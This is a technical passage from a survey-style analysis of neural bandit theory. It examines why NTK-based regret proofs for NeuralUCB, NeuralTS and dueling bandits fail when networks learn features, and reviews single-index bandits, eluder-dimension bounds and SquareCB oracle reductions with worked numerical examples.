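The regret proofs also need the sum of the bonuses to grow slowly. They bound the sum of the squared bonuses by 2 log(det Z_T / det λI), and this inequality holds for any sequence of vectors, including changing gradients. The next step replaces the gradients in Z_T with those at initialization and bounds the result by the log-determinant of the fixed kernel matrix H. This step fails if the gradients change, because H no longer limits det Z_T, so the proof no longer bounds regret in terms of the effective dimension d̃.

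Suppose the learner plays one arm 10,000 times and its feature vector has length 1. With fixed features and λ = 1, the log-determinant is log(10,001), or about 9.2. If the network instead retrains every 100 rounds and each retraining makes the feature vector orthogonal to all earlier ones, the log-determinant is 100 × log(101), or about 460. The fixed-kernel argument rules out this extreme case, but nothing replaces that argument when the network learns features.

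The general fallback is to bound the log-determinant using the parameter count p. For feature vectors of length at most 1, this bound is p log(1 + T/(pλ)), which is about 1,350 for the 420-parameter network. The leading term of the regret bound is then about 135,000, or 13 times the trivial bound. For a network of any size, the log-determinant is at most T log(1 + 1/λ) because Z_T contains only T vectors, but this limit is also far too large to be useful.

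### A zero gradient is not enough for duels

The dueling proof's zero-gradient assumption removes the need to compare two gradient descent paths. However, the resulting equation contains gradients at the trained parameters, and the confidence ellipsoid requires gradients at initialization.

Let z_s be the gradient difference of the pair in round s at θ₀, z̃_s the same difference at θ_t, and ℓ_s = ⟨z_s, θ_t − θ₀⟩ the linearised prediction. Verma and colleagues collect the discrepancy in two correction terms:

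A₁ = (1/m) Σ_s (μ(ℓ_s) − y_s)(z_s − z̃_s)

A₂ = (1/m) Σ_s (μ(ℓ_s) − μ(Δf_s(θ_t))) z̃_s

A₁ comes from the change in the gradients, and A₂ comes from the gap between the linearised and actual predictions. Both are negligible in a very wide lazy network. If the gradient differences change by c√m, the proof's bound on A₁ adds ct/√(κ_μλ) to the confidence radius. With κ_μ = 0.105 and λ = 1, c must be at most 0.00003 to keep this added term below 1 after 10,000 comparisons. Widening the network does not help if it keeps learning features as it widens.

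The terms can be large even when training is perfect, as with the earlier network f(x) = a·b·x, starting at a = 1 and b = 0. Let the arms be x = ½ and x = −½, with true rewards of 1 and −1. After 10,000 comparisons in which the better arm wins 88% of the time, training with λ = 1 ends at a = 1.75 and b = 1.14. The loss gradient is zero and the network predicts the correct reward difference of 2.00.

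The linearised prediction from the same parameters is b, or 1.14. A₁ and A₂ together have a length of about 1,200. The distance from θ_t to the true parameter θ* is about 86 in the ellipsoid's norm, while the proof's radius is about 41. The ellipsoid therefore does not contain θ*, and the proof fails here even though the network's prediction is right.

### What survives

Several parts of the proofs do not depend on lazy training:

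- **The noise inequality.** The result of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues allows features to change between rounds, provided that the feature vector for round s is fixed before the reward of round s arrives. NeuralUCB's matrix meets this condition because it uses gradients at θ_{s−1}. NeuralTS uses θ_s, which training has already fitted to that reward, so its matrix does not. Gradients at θ₀ always do.
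- **The step from intervals to regret.** A valid interval still limits an optimistic learner's loss in each round to a multiple of the interval's half-width, for single arms and for duels, however the learner obtained it.
- **The bound on the bonuses in terms of Z_T.** A user can calculate the log-determinant of Z_T after a run, but cannot predict its growth from a fixed kernel.

The NeuralTS proof separates the bound on the network's error from the Thompson sampling argument. Zhang and colleagues define an event in which the network's error on every arm is at most νσ + ε(m), where σ is the arm's uncertainty and ε(m) is the approximation error. The rest of the proof follows ordinary Thompson sampling, and the approximation error adds at most 4ε(m) to the expected regret of each round. A new proof that established this event for a network with learned features could reuse most of that argument.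 It would still have to make the approximation error small, since an error of 0.01 per prediction would add 400 to the regret bound over 10,000 rounds.

NeuralUCB₀ keeps its guarantee at sufficient width because it never trains the network. Its user gives up any benefit from learned features.

### What the user loses

Without a valid confidence interval, the exploration multiplier is a tuning parameter. The user can choose it by experiment, but has no guarantee that the bonus covers the network's error. A multiplier that worked on past data may fail when the network retrains and its features change.

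The user also loses the guarantee on how fast regret grows. Average regret may fall for 10,000 rounds and then level off above zero, because the theorem no longer rules out a constant loss per round when the network underestimates the reward of a better arm.

For preference learning, the most important guarantee lost may be the error bound on reward differences, because it would cover pairs that nobody has compared, for which a user has no direct evidence. Testing the model on held-out comparisons can replace part of this guarantee, but it measures average accuracy on pairs like those in the test set, so it can miss a large error on a rare pair.

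### Learned features can still lower regret

None of this implies high regret. In the dueling example, the network was right even though its ellipsoid was wrong, and learned features may partly explain why NeuralUCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB₀.

The network b(1 + ax) can also provide an example that supports the objection. If the true reward were 4 for x = 1 and 1.73 for x = 0, the trained network would be almost exactly right about both arms. A linear function of the initial gradients could not express this reward, and the interval of 3.96 ± 0.72 would miss it at x = 0. If feature learning concentrates the gradients in fewer directions, it can also reduce the log-determinant of Z_T, and the learner would then need less exploration.

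The objection is correct about regret, but the guarantee still fails. After 100 plays of x = 1, the learner has the same data and the same trained network whether the reward at x = 0 is 4 or 1.73. In supervised learning, a test set would show which features generalise, but a bandit learner collects its own data and may never try the arm that would show the mistake. Any guarantee for learned features therefore needs either an assumption about which rewards are possible or enough exploration to tell them apart.

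## Regret guarantees for rewards whose features are learned

A single-index model restricts the reward to the form h(x) = q(⟨w, x⟩), where the direction w and the one-variable function q are both unknown. Two of the three synthetic rewards in the NeuralUCB experiments have this form. Once a learner has found w, it only has to learn q. The direction w is a feature that the learner gets from the data, not from the initial weights.

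Several proofs show that trained networks can find w from random examples. Others give regret bounds for single-index bandits, but for algorithms that don't use a network. Reductions to regression could connect these two sets of results if a network that learns features met the error bound the reductions require.

### How much a fixed kernel misses

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) gives a separation theorem for a single neuron, σ(⟨w, x⟩), with a known activation σ. From n examples with random d-dimensional inputs, gradient descent on one neuron reaches a squared error of order (d log d)/n, provided that n is at least of order d log d. A kernel method needs far more examples if its kernel stays the same when all inputs are rotated. For any whole number ℓ and small δ > 0, if

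d^(ℓ+δ) ≤ n ≤ d^(ℓ+1−δ)

then its error is at least the part of σ that polynomials of degree ℓ cannot express. The NTK of a fully connected network is a kernel of this type, since on the sphere it depends only on the angle between two inputs.

For d = 20, d log d is about 60, d³ is 8,000 and d⁴ is 160,000. The theorem concerns large d, so these numbers are only a guide, but going by them, a kernel would learn roughly the cubic part of the reward in 10,000 rounds. How much of the reward it misses depends on σ. If ⟨w, x⟩ is Gaussian with variance 1, the best cubic polynomial captures 97% of the variance of a ReLU but only 1% of the variance of cos(3⟨w, x⟩).

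The comparison favours gradient descent because it trains one neuron with exactly the right activation here. For networks that must also learn q, the difficulty depends on the information exponent s, which is the lowest degree with a nonzero coefficient when q is expanded in the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. These polynomials are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The exponent is 1 for a ReLU, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. When s is large, the reward has little correlation with any simple function of ⟨w, x⟩, and the first gradient steps carry little information about w.

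*Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) shows that a three-layer network can learn a single-index reward q(⟨w, x⟩) from about d examples, while kernel methods need d^p if q is a polynomial of degree p. The proof requires the reward to be linearly correlated with ⟨w, x⟩, which is the case s = 1. For general s, *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) needs about d^(s/2+2) examples for a two-layer network trained in two stages. This is fewer than d^p only if p > s/2 + 2. The quadratic rewards in the bandit experiments have s = p = 2, so with d = 20 the bounds are about 8,000 examples for the network and 400 for the kernel method.

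*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) replaces s with the generative exponent, the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the observed outcomes can produce. For example, z³ − 3z exceeds 3 only when z is above about 2.1. If a learner records only whether the reward exceeds 3, the recorded outcome is correlated with z, so the exponent falls from 3 to 1. Networks can achieve a similar effect by training repeatedly on the same data, according to *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery* (2025). Neural bandits already reuse data in this way when they retrain.

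This improvement is not possible with clicks or duels. Their outcomes take only two values, 0 and 1, so any transformation of an outcome is a linear function of it, and the generative exponent equals the information exponent.

*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) describes a further improvement when w has few nonzero entries. If s = 1, gradient descent on a diagonal linear network nearly reaches the information-theoretic limit for sparse w. A diagonal linear network is a simple model in which each input's weight is a product of parameters.

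### From random examples to regret

These theorems assume independent random inputs, while a bandit algorithm chooses its inputs. A learner can still use them if the arms in every round are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It plays random arms for n rounds, trains on the results, then plays the arm with the highest prediction in each later round. If the mean squared error after training is e², the expected regret in each later round is at most 2√K·e, because the regret is at most twice the largest prediction error among the K arms.

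For the single neuron, e² is of order (d log d)/n. With K = 4, d = 20, T = 10,000, rewards between 0 and 1 and unstated constants set to 1, about 2,900 random rounds minimise the regret bound, giving about 8,600. This is only slightly below the trivial bound of 10,000, and it grows like T^(2/3), but the proof does not rely on comparing the neuron with its linearisation.

### Rewards that are hard to find

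Optimising even a single ReLU unit can take a number of plays exponential in the dimension if the learner may play any point in a ball. In *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) prove that, for noiseless rewards of the form ReLU(⟨w, x⟩ + b), finding an action within ε of the best can take on the order of ε^(−(d−2)) plays, where d is the dimension.

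Their example of a hard case is the reward ReLU(⟨w, x⟩ − 0.9), where w has length 1. The reward is zero unless x points close to the direction of w. In 20 dimensions, about one direction in 70 million gives a positive reward. Each play that returns zero rules out an equally small share of the possible directions w, so a learner with 10,000 plays has about a 0.014% chance of finding any reward, however it chooses its plays.

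This example needs the bias b, because without it the unit is active on half of all directions and random play soon finds a reward. *Stochastic Bandits with ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) proves √T regret for one-layer ReLU rewards with the OFU-ReLU algorithm. The algorithm first explores at random to estimate the ReLU parameters. Once the estimates are accurate enough, the reward is linear in transformed features, and the algorithm switches to a linear UCB method. This result is compatible with the lower bound only if its conditions exclude rewards with a tiny active region, or if its constants grow exponentially with the dimension.

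The lower bound matters less when each round offers only a few arms. With four random arms per round, the chance that any of the 40,000 arms offered over 10,000 rounds lies in the active region is below 0.1%. A learner that never finds the region then has almost no regret, because the best available arm almost always has a reward of zero too.

### Why optimism can explore too much

Proofs for nonlinear UCB algorithms often use the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep encountering arms whose rewards it cannot yet predict. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, define it through the longest sequence of arms x_i and candidate reward functions f_i such that, for every i,

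|f_i(x_i) − h(x_i)| > ε and Σ_{j<i} (f_i(x_j) − h(x_j))² ≤ ε²

Each function f_i nearly agrees with the true reward h on all earlier arms but differs from h on the next arm. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest such sequence of arms at any scale of at least ε, for the worst-case h.

For linear rewards with parameter norm at most R, the eluder dimension is of order d log(R/ε). For one ReLU unit with a bias, Li and colleagues show that it is at least (R/(4ε))^(d/2). With d = 20, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, these expressions are about 92 and 10¹⁴. The proof places many points on the sphere, far enough apart that for each point there is a ReLU unit that is positive there and zero at all the others. Observing zero at one point then gives no information about the value at the next.

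However, a model can have a small eluder dimension without being nearly linear. Li and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which multiply together a subset of d inputs, each −1 or 1. Their eluder dimension is at most d, but writing them as a generalised linear model with any increasing activation takes at least 2^(d/2) − 1 dimensions. Earlier work cited by Li and colleagues found that, for functions in a kernel's space, the eluder dimension is equivalent to the information gain, which relates it to the d̃ of the neural proofs.

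Preference feedback adds two complications. The first is the flat tails of the logistic function. For generalised linear models, Li and colleagues' upper bound contains the squared ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest, and *Eluder dimension* (2026) gives a lower bound that also depends on how much the slope decreases as the input moves away from zero. The second is the unknown constant in the reward. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows that adding this constant raises the dimension in the linear bound only from d to d + 1, but raises the general bound from dim to order H·dim^1.5/ε, where H is the range of the reward.

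A large eluder dimension can reveal a weakness of optimism, although it does not prove that a problem is hard. Dong and colleagues study a linear reward on the sphere and a UCB learner that also considers two-layer networks of width d. Even with the tightest valid upper bound, this learner needs exponentially many rounds because it keeps testing directions where a hidden unit might add reward, and each test eliminates only a tiny fraction of the possible networks.

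The ViOlin algorithm looks for a local maximum of the reward rather than exploring optimistically. It trains a model to predict the reward and its first two derivatives, then plays the action that the model predicts is best. For noiseless two-layer rewards, its regret relative to an ε-approximate local maximum is at most of order T^(3/4)/ε². If the reward is also concave in the action, its ordinary regret is at most of order T^(7/8). Neither rate depends on the action dimension.

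### Bandits that estimate a single direction

If rewards increase with ⟨w, x⟩, a learner only needs the direction w to rank the arms. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Single Index Bandits*, estimate it without knowing q. They assume that each round's arms are independent draws from a distribution with known density p, and use the score S(x) = −∇ log p(x). If y is the reward of a randomly chosen arm x, Stein's identity gives

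E[y S(x)] = E[q′(⟨w, x⟩)] w

For standard Gaussian arms, S(x) = x, so the average of reward times context is parallel to w. Kang and colleagues truncate extreme values before averaging and obtain an error of order √(d/n) from n examples.

The first algorithm, STOR, plays about (dT)^(2/3) random rounds, estimates w and then always picks the arm with the largest estimated index. ESTOR works in epochs of doubling length and picks arms greedily after the first epoch. Greedy choices distort the distribution of the played arms, but the selection rule is known, so the algorithm can calculate the new density and its score. Random variation in the available arms provides the exploration. A third algorithm, GSTOR, allows q to rise and fall, and estimates it from a second batch of random rounds.

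Ma and Cai (2025), in *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards*, study a fixed set of arms that share one context per round, where each arm has its own direction and its own q. They estimate a direction by finding the one that best reproduces the ranking of the observed rewards, and then fit q with local polynomials. The algorithm updates in about log T epochs and eliminates arms that appear worse. Its regret, up to logarithms, is

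T^(1−(1+α)β/(2β+1)) + T(d/T)^((1+α)/2)

where β is the smoothness of q and the margin parameter α is larger when near-ties between the best arms are rarer. Ma and Cai prove a matching lower bound for a range of α and β. The dimension enters only through the second term, which is the cost of learning the directions.

*Kernel Single-Index Bandits* (Arya, Bhattacharjee and Sriperumbudur, 2026) uses a similar model with an ε-greedy algorithm called K-SIEGE. The algorithm combines Stein's identity with kernel ridge regression on the estimated one-dimensional index, and weights each observation by the inverse of the probability that its arm was chosen. The paper also gives confidence intervals for the directions and for q that are valid for adaptively collected data. These intervals do not depend on lazy training, but they are asymptotic. Those for q cover chosen points, whereas the NeuralUCB proof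 needs intervals that hold for all arms in all rounds.

The table omits logarithms and constants, and uses d = 20, K = 4 and T = 10,000 for its last column.

| Algorithm | Main conditions | Regret rate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOR | Increasing q, random arms with known density | d^(2/3)T^(2/3) | 3,400 |
| ESTOR | As for STOR, plus a condition on the density of projected arms | dK^(3/2)√T | 16,000 |
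| GSTOR | Gaussian arms, q with positive average slope | d^(3/8)T^(3/4) | 3,100 |
| Ma and Cai's algorithm | Ranks of rewards increase with the index, α = β = 1 | T^(1/3) + d | 42 |
| K-SIEGE | Known score function, Lipschitz q common to all arms | √T | 100, with no dependence on d shown |

The best rate in T does not always give the lowest bound. ESTOR's bound is above the trivial one at 10,000 rounds and falls below STOR's only after about 100 million. Kang and colleagues show that for Gaussian arms the factor K^(3/2) improves to √(log K) when K is large, which would reduce 16,000 to about 2,400. GSTOR also requires d¹⁵ to be at most of order T². With a constant of 1, d can be at most 3 at T = 10,000, so GSTOR's value in the table is not guaranteed. Ma and Cai's value is so low because α = 1 makes near-ties rare, an assumption that none of the NeuralUCB theorems make.

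None of these algorithms trains a neural network. Their conditions also exclude the single-index rewards in the NeuralUCB experiments, 10(aᵀx)² and cos(3aᵀx). Both are even functions of aᵀx, so their average slope is zero and Stein's identity gives no information about a. For Gaussian inputs, a nonzero average slope means an information exponent of 1, which is also the easiest case for a neural network to learn.

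The Stein estimate extends to duels. If x₁ and x₂ are random arms and y records whether x₁ wins, then

E[y S(x₁)] = E[μ′(h(x₁) − h(x₂)) q′(⟨w, x₁⟩)] w

For increasing q, this again points along w. A duelling version of STOR could first play random pairs, then choose the arm with the highest estimated index for both positions. Its error would depend on the average slope of μ over random pairs, whereas the bound for NDB-UCB contains the smallest slope κ_μ.

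### Exploring with a regression oracle

A different approach leaves the reward model open and asks only for accurate predictions. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that the eluder dimension can be too pessimistic for a ReLU neuron, and that a different algorithm does better. SquareCB, which Foster and Rakhlin introduced in 2020, is an algorithm that does not need confidence intervals. In each round, a regression oracle predicts the reward f̂(a) of every arm. If b is the arm with the highest prediction, SquareCB plays each other arm a with probability

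p(a) = 1 / (K + γ(f̂(b) − f̂(a)))

and plays b with the remaining probability. An arm that looks much worse than b gets little probability, and a larger γ means less exploration. With K = 4 and γ = 40, for example, an arm with a predicted gap of 0.1 has a probability of 1/8, and one with a gap of 0.9 has a probability of 1/40.

The proof balances two cases for the best arm a*. If its prediction is roughly right, then b is nearly as good and the learner loses little. If its prediction is too low by a large amount, the learner still plays a* with probability at least 1/(K + γ(f̂(b) − f̂(a*))), so the oracle often pays for its mistake. Combining these cases gives an expected loss per round of at most

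2K/γ + (γ/2) Σ_a p(a)(f̂(a) − h(a))²

Let E be the sum over all rounds of the expected squared prediction errors. With the best γ, regret is at most 2√(KTE). If the oracle's squared-loss regression regret, R_Sq(T), is measured against a function class that contains h, then E is at most R_Sq(T). This gives a regret bound of order √(KT·R_Sq(T)), which Deb and colleagues state for SquareCB.

This argument uses no gradients, kernels or ellipsoids, and it holds however f̂ is produced. For K = 4 and T = 10,000, the bound is below T if E is below 625, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 0.25 per prediction. The factor K remains a problem for continuous action sets, so the reduction does not contradict the lower bound of Dong and colleagues.

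Saha and Krishnamurthy gave a reduction for contextual dueling bandits in 2022, in which the oracle predicts which of two arms will win. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a simple version follows from the calculation above. The learner plays b as its first arm and draws the second with the SquareCB probabilities. The first arm's error relative to itself is zero, and the same two cases bound its loss as well as the second arm's. If R is the total squared error in the predicted win probabilities, average regret is at most

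(1.5/κ_μ) √(KTR)

where κ_μ covers the predicted differences as well as the true ones. The flat tails of the logistic function therefore still affect the bound, even though linearisation does not.

### Linearisation inside the oracle

Deb and colleagues apply the reduction to neural networks in two algorithms. NeuSquareCB uses SquareCB with squared loss, and its stated regret bound is of order √(KT). NeuFastCB uses a related rule with cross-entropy loss, and its stated bound is of order √(KL*) + K, where L* is the total loss of the best policy. Neither bound contains the effective dimension, and neither algorithm inverts a matrix.

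(The NeuSquareCB pseudocode prints the gap in p(a) with the wrong sign for losses, which can make probabilities negative.)

The oracle takes one gradient step per round and keeps the network's weights within a ball around θ₀. Standard proofs for online gradient descent require convex losses, but a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights. Deb and colleagues show that the loss is convex within this ball up to an error of order 1/√m, because the network is almost linear in its weights there. They also assume that the NTK matrix at θ₀ has a positive smallest eigenvalue and that the width m is polynomial in T. The proof uses linearisation to analyse the oracle rather than to build a confidence ellipsoid, so it still excludes networks that learn features as they widen.

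The √(KT) bound can't hold for every reward that these assumptions allow. The coin-flip rewards that made NeuralUCB's bound vacuous satisfy the assumptions if, for example, the contexts are mutually orthogonal. With four arms, any learner's regret on those rewards averages at least about 0.44T, however wide its network is.

The problem appears to lie in the step that gives the oracle a regression regret of order log T. That step adds a small random perturbation to the network's output so that each round's loss has a unique minimum, and assumes that the loss rises around this minimum at a rate that does not shrink with the width m. But a network's prediction for one context barely changes when the weights move at right angles to its gradient. In those directions only the perturbation raises the loss, at a rate of order 1/√m. The regression regret bound then becomes order √m log T, which is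 far above T at the required widths. Deb and colleagues acknowledge this factor of √m for a proof based on strong convexity, but their alternative does not avoid it.

A weaker bound holds without the perturbation. For a very wide network and a fixed reward norm S, ordinary online gradient descent has a regression regret of order √T, which SquareCB converts into a bandit regret of order √K·T^(3/4). Deb and colleagues describe this rate as the standard result they set out to improve. With K = 4, T = 10,000 and constants of 1, it gives 2,000 whatever the effective dimension is. For contexts spread over a sphere in 20 dimensions, the first term of NeuralUCB's bound was 480,000. The coin-flip rewards are consistent with the weaker bound because their norm S grows like √T.

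NeuFastCB's bound is meant to be small when the best policy's total loss, L*, is low, but the regression theorem behind it requires every observed loss to lie between z and 1 − z for some z > 0. L* is then at least zT, so the bound is still of order √T.

Deb and colleagues run their experiments with ReLU networks that have 100 hidden units and no perturbation, although the theory assumes smooth activations. They test six classification data sets and every 500 rounds present more examples from the class on which the learner is least accurate. NeuFastCB has lower regret than NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and two other neural baselines on all six. This is evidence that inverse-gap exploration works well with a trained network, and the reduction would explain the low regret if the network's prediction errors were small. Those errors can be measured directly on synthetic problems, where h is known.

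### Could an oracle learn features?

An oracle can cover feature learning only if it has a bound on E that holds for the arms the bandit plays. Kang and colleagues argue that such an oracle is impossible to implement for single-index models, because the known estimators either have only asymptotic guarantees or need independent inputs from a special distribution. Their objection applies to practical estimators, but it does not show that such a bound is impossible to obtain from the data in principle.

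If q is Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded, a finite list of directions and curves can approximate every single-index reward to within ε. The exponential weights method predicts with a weighted average over the list, giving more weight to candidates that have predicted well. Its squared-loss regret is of order log N for N candidates, for any contexts. For single-index rewards, log N is about d log(1/ε) + 1/ε, and the approximation adds at most ε²T to the regret. With ε = T^(−1/3), d = 20 and T = 10,000, the total is about 100 with constants of 1, and SquareCB's regret bound is about 4,000 for four arms. The obstacle is computing the average, since the list would contain around 10³⁶ candidates.

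Gradient training avoids the list, but its guarantee must account for features that change during training. *Continuous-time Online Learning via Mean-Field Neural Networks* (Bayraktar, Han and Zhang, 2026) analyses a two-layer network whose output is the average of its hidden units. This is the scaling α(m) = 1/m, under which an infinitely wide network can keep learning features. The network trains continuously on a stream of inputs X_t and responses Y_t, with added noise and a penalty on large weights.

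This is online learning with full information. The learner sees the response to every input and takes no actions, and its predictions do not affect which data arrive. Regret compares the learner's prediction loss with that of a benchmark network, rather than measuring the reward lost by choosing worse arms.

Bayraktar and colleagues prove that regret against the best fixed distribution of weights stays below a constant if the objective is displacement convex. Roughly, this means that the objective is convex as hidden units move in straight lines from one configuration to another. Without that condition, their bounds grow linearly with time. They explain that one cannot expect sublinear regret in that case because independent random increments drive the data.

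A linear bound on the total squared error E is too weak for SquareCB. If E is cT, the reduction gives a bandit regret of 2√(Kc)·T. With four arms and c = 0.01, this is 0.4T, which allows an average regret of 0.4 per round however large T is. A useful oracle theorem would have to show that the error grows more slowly than T when contexts depend on the network's earlier predictions. For duels, it would also have to control errors in the differences between arms, using only binary outcomes. Transforming binary labels cannot lower the information exponent.
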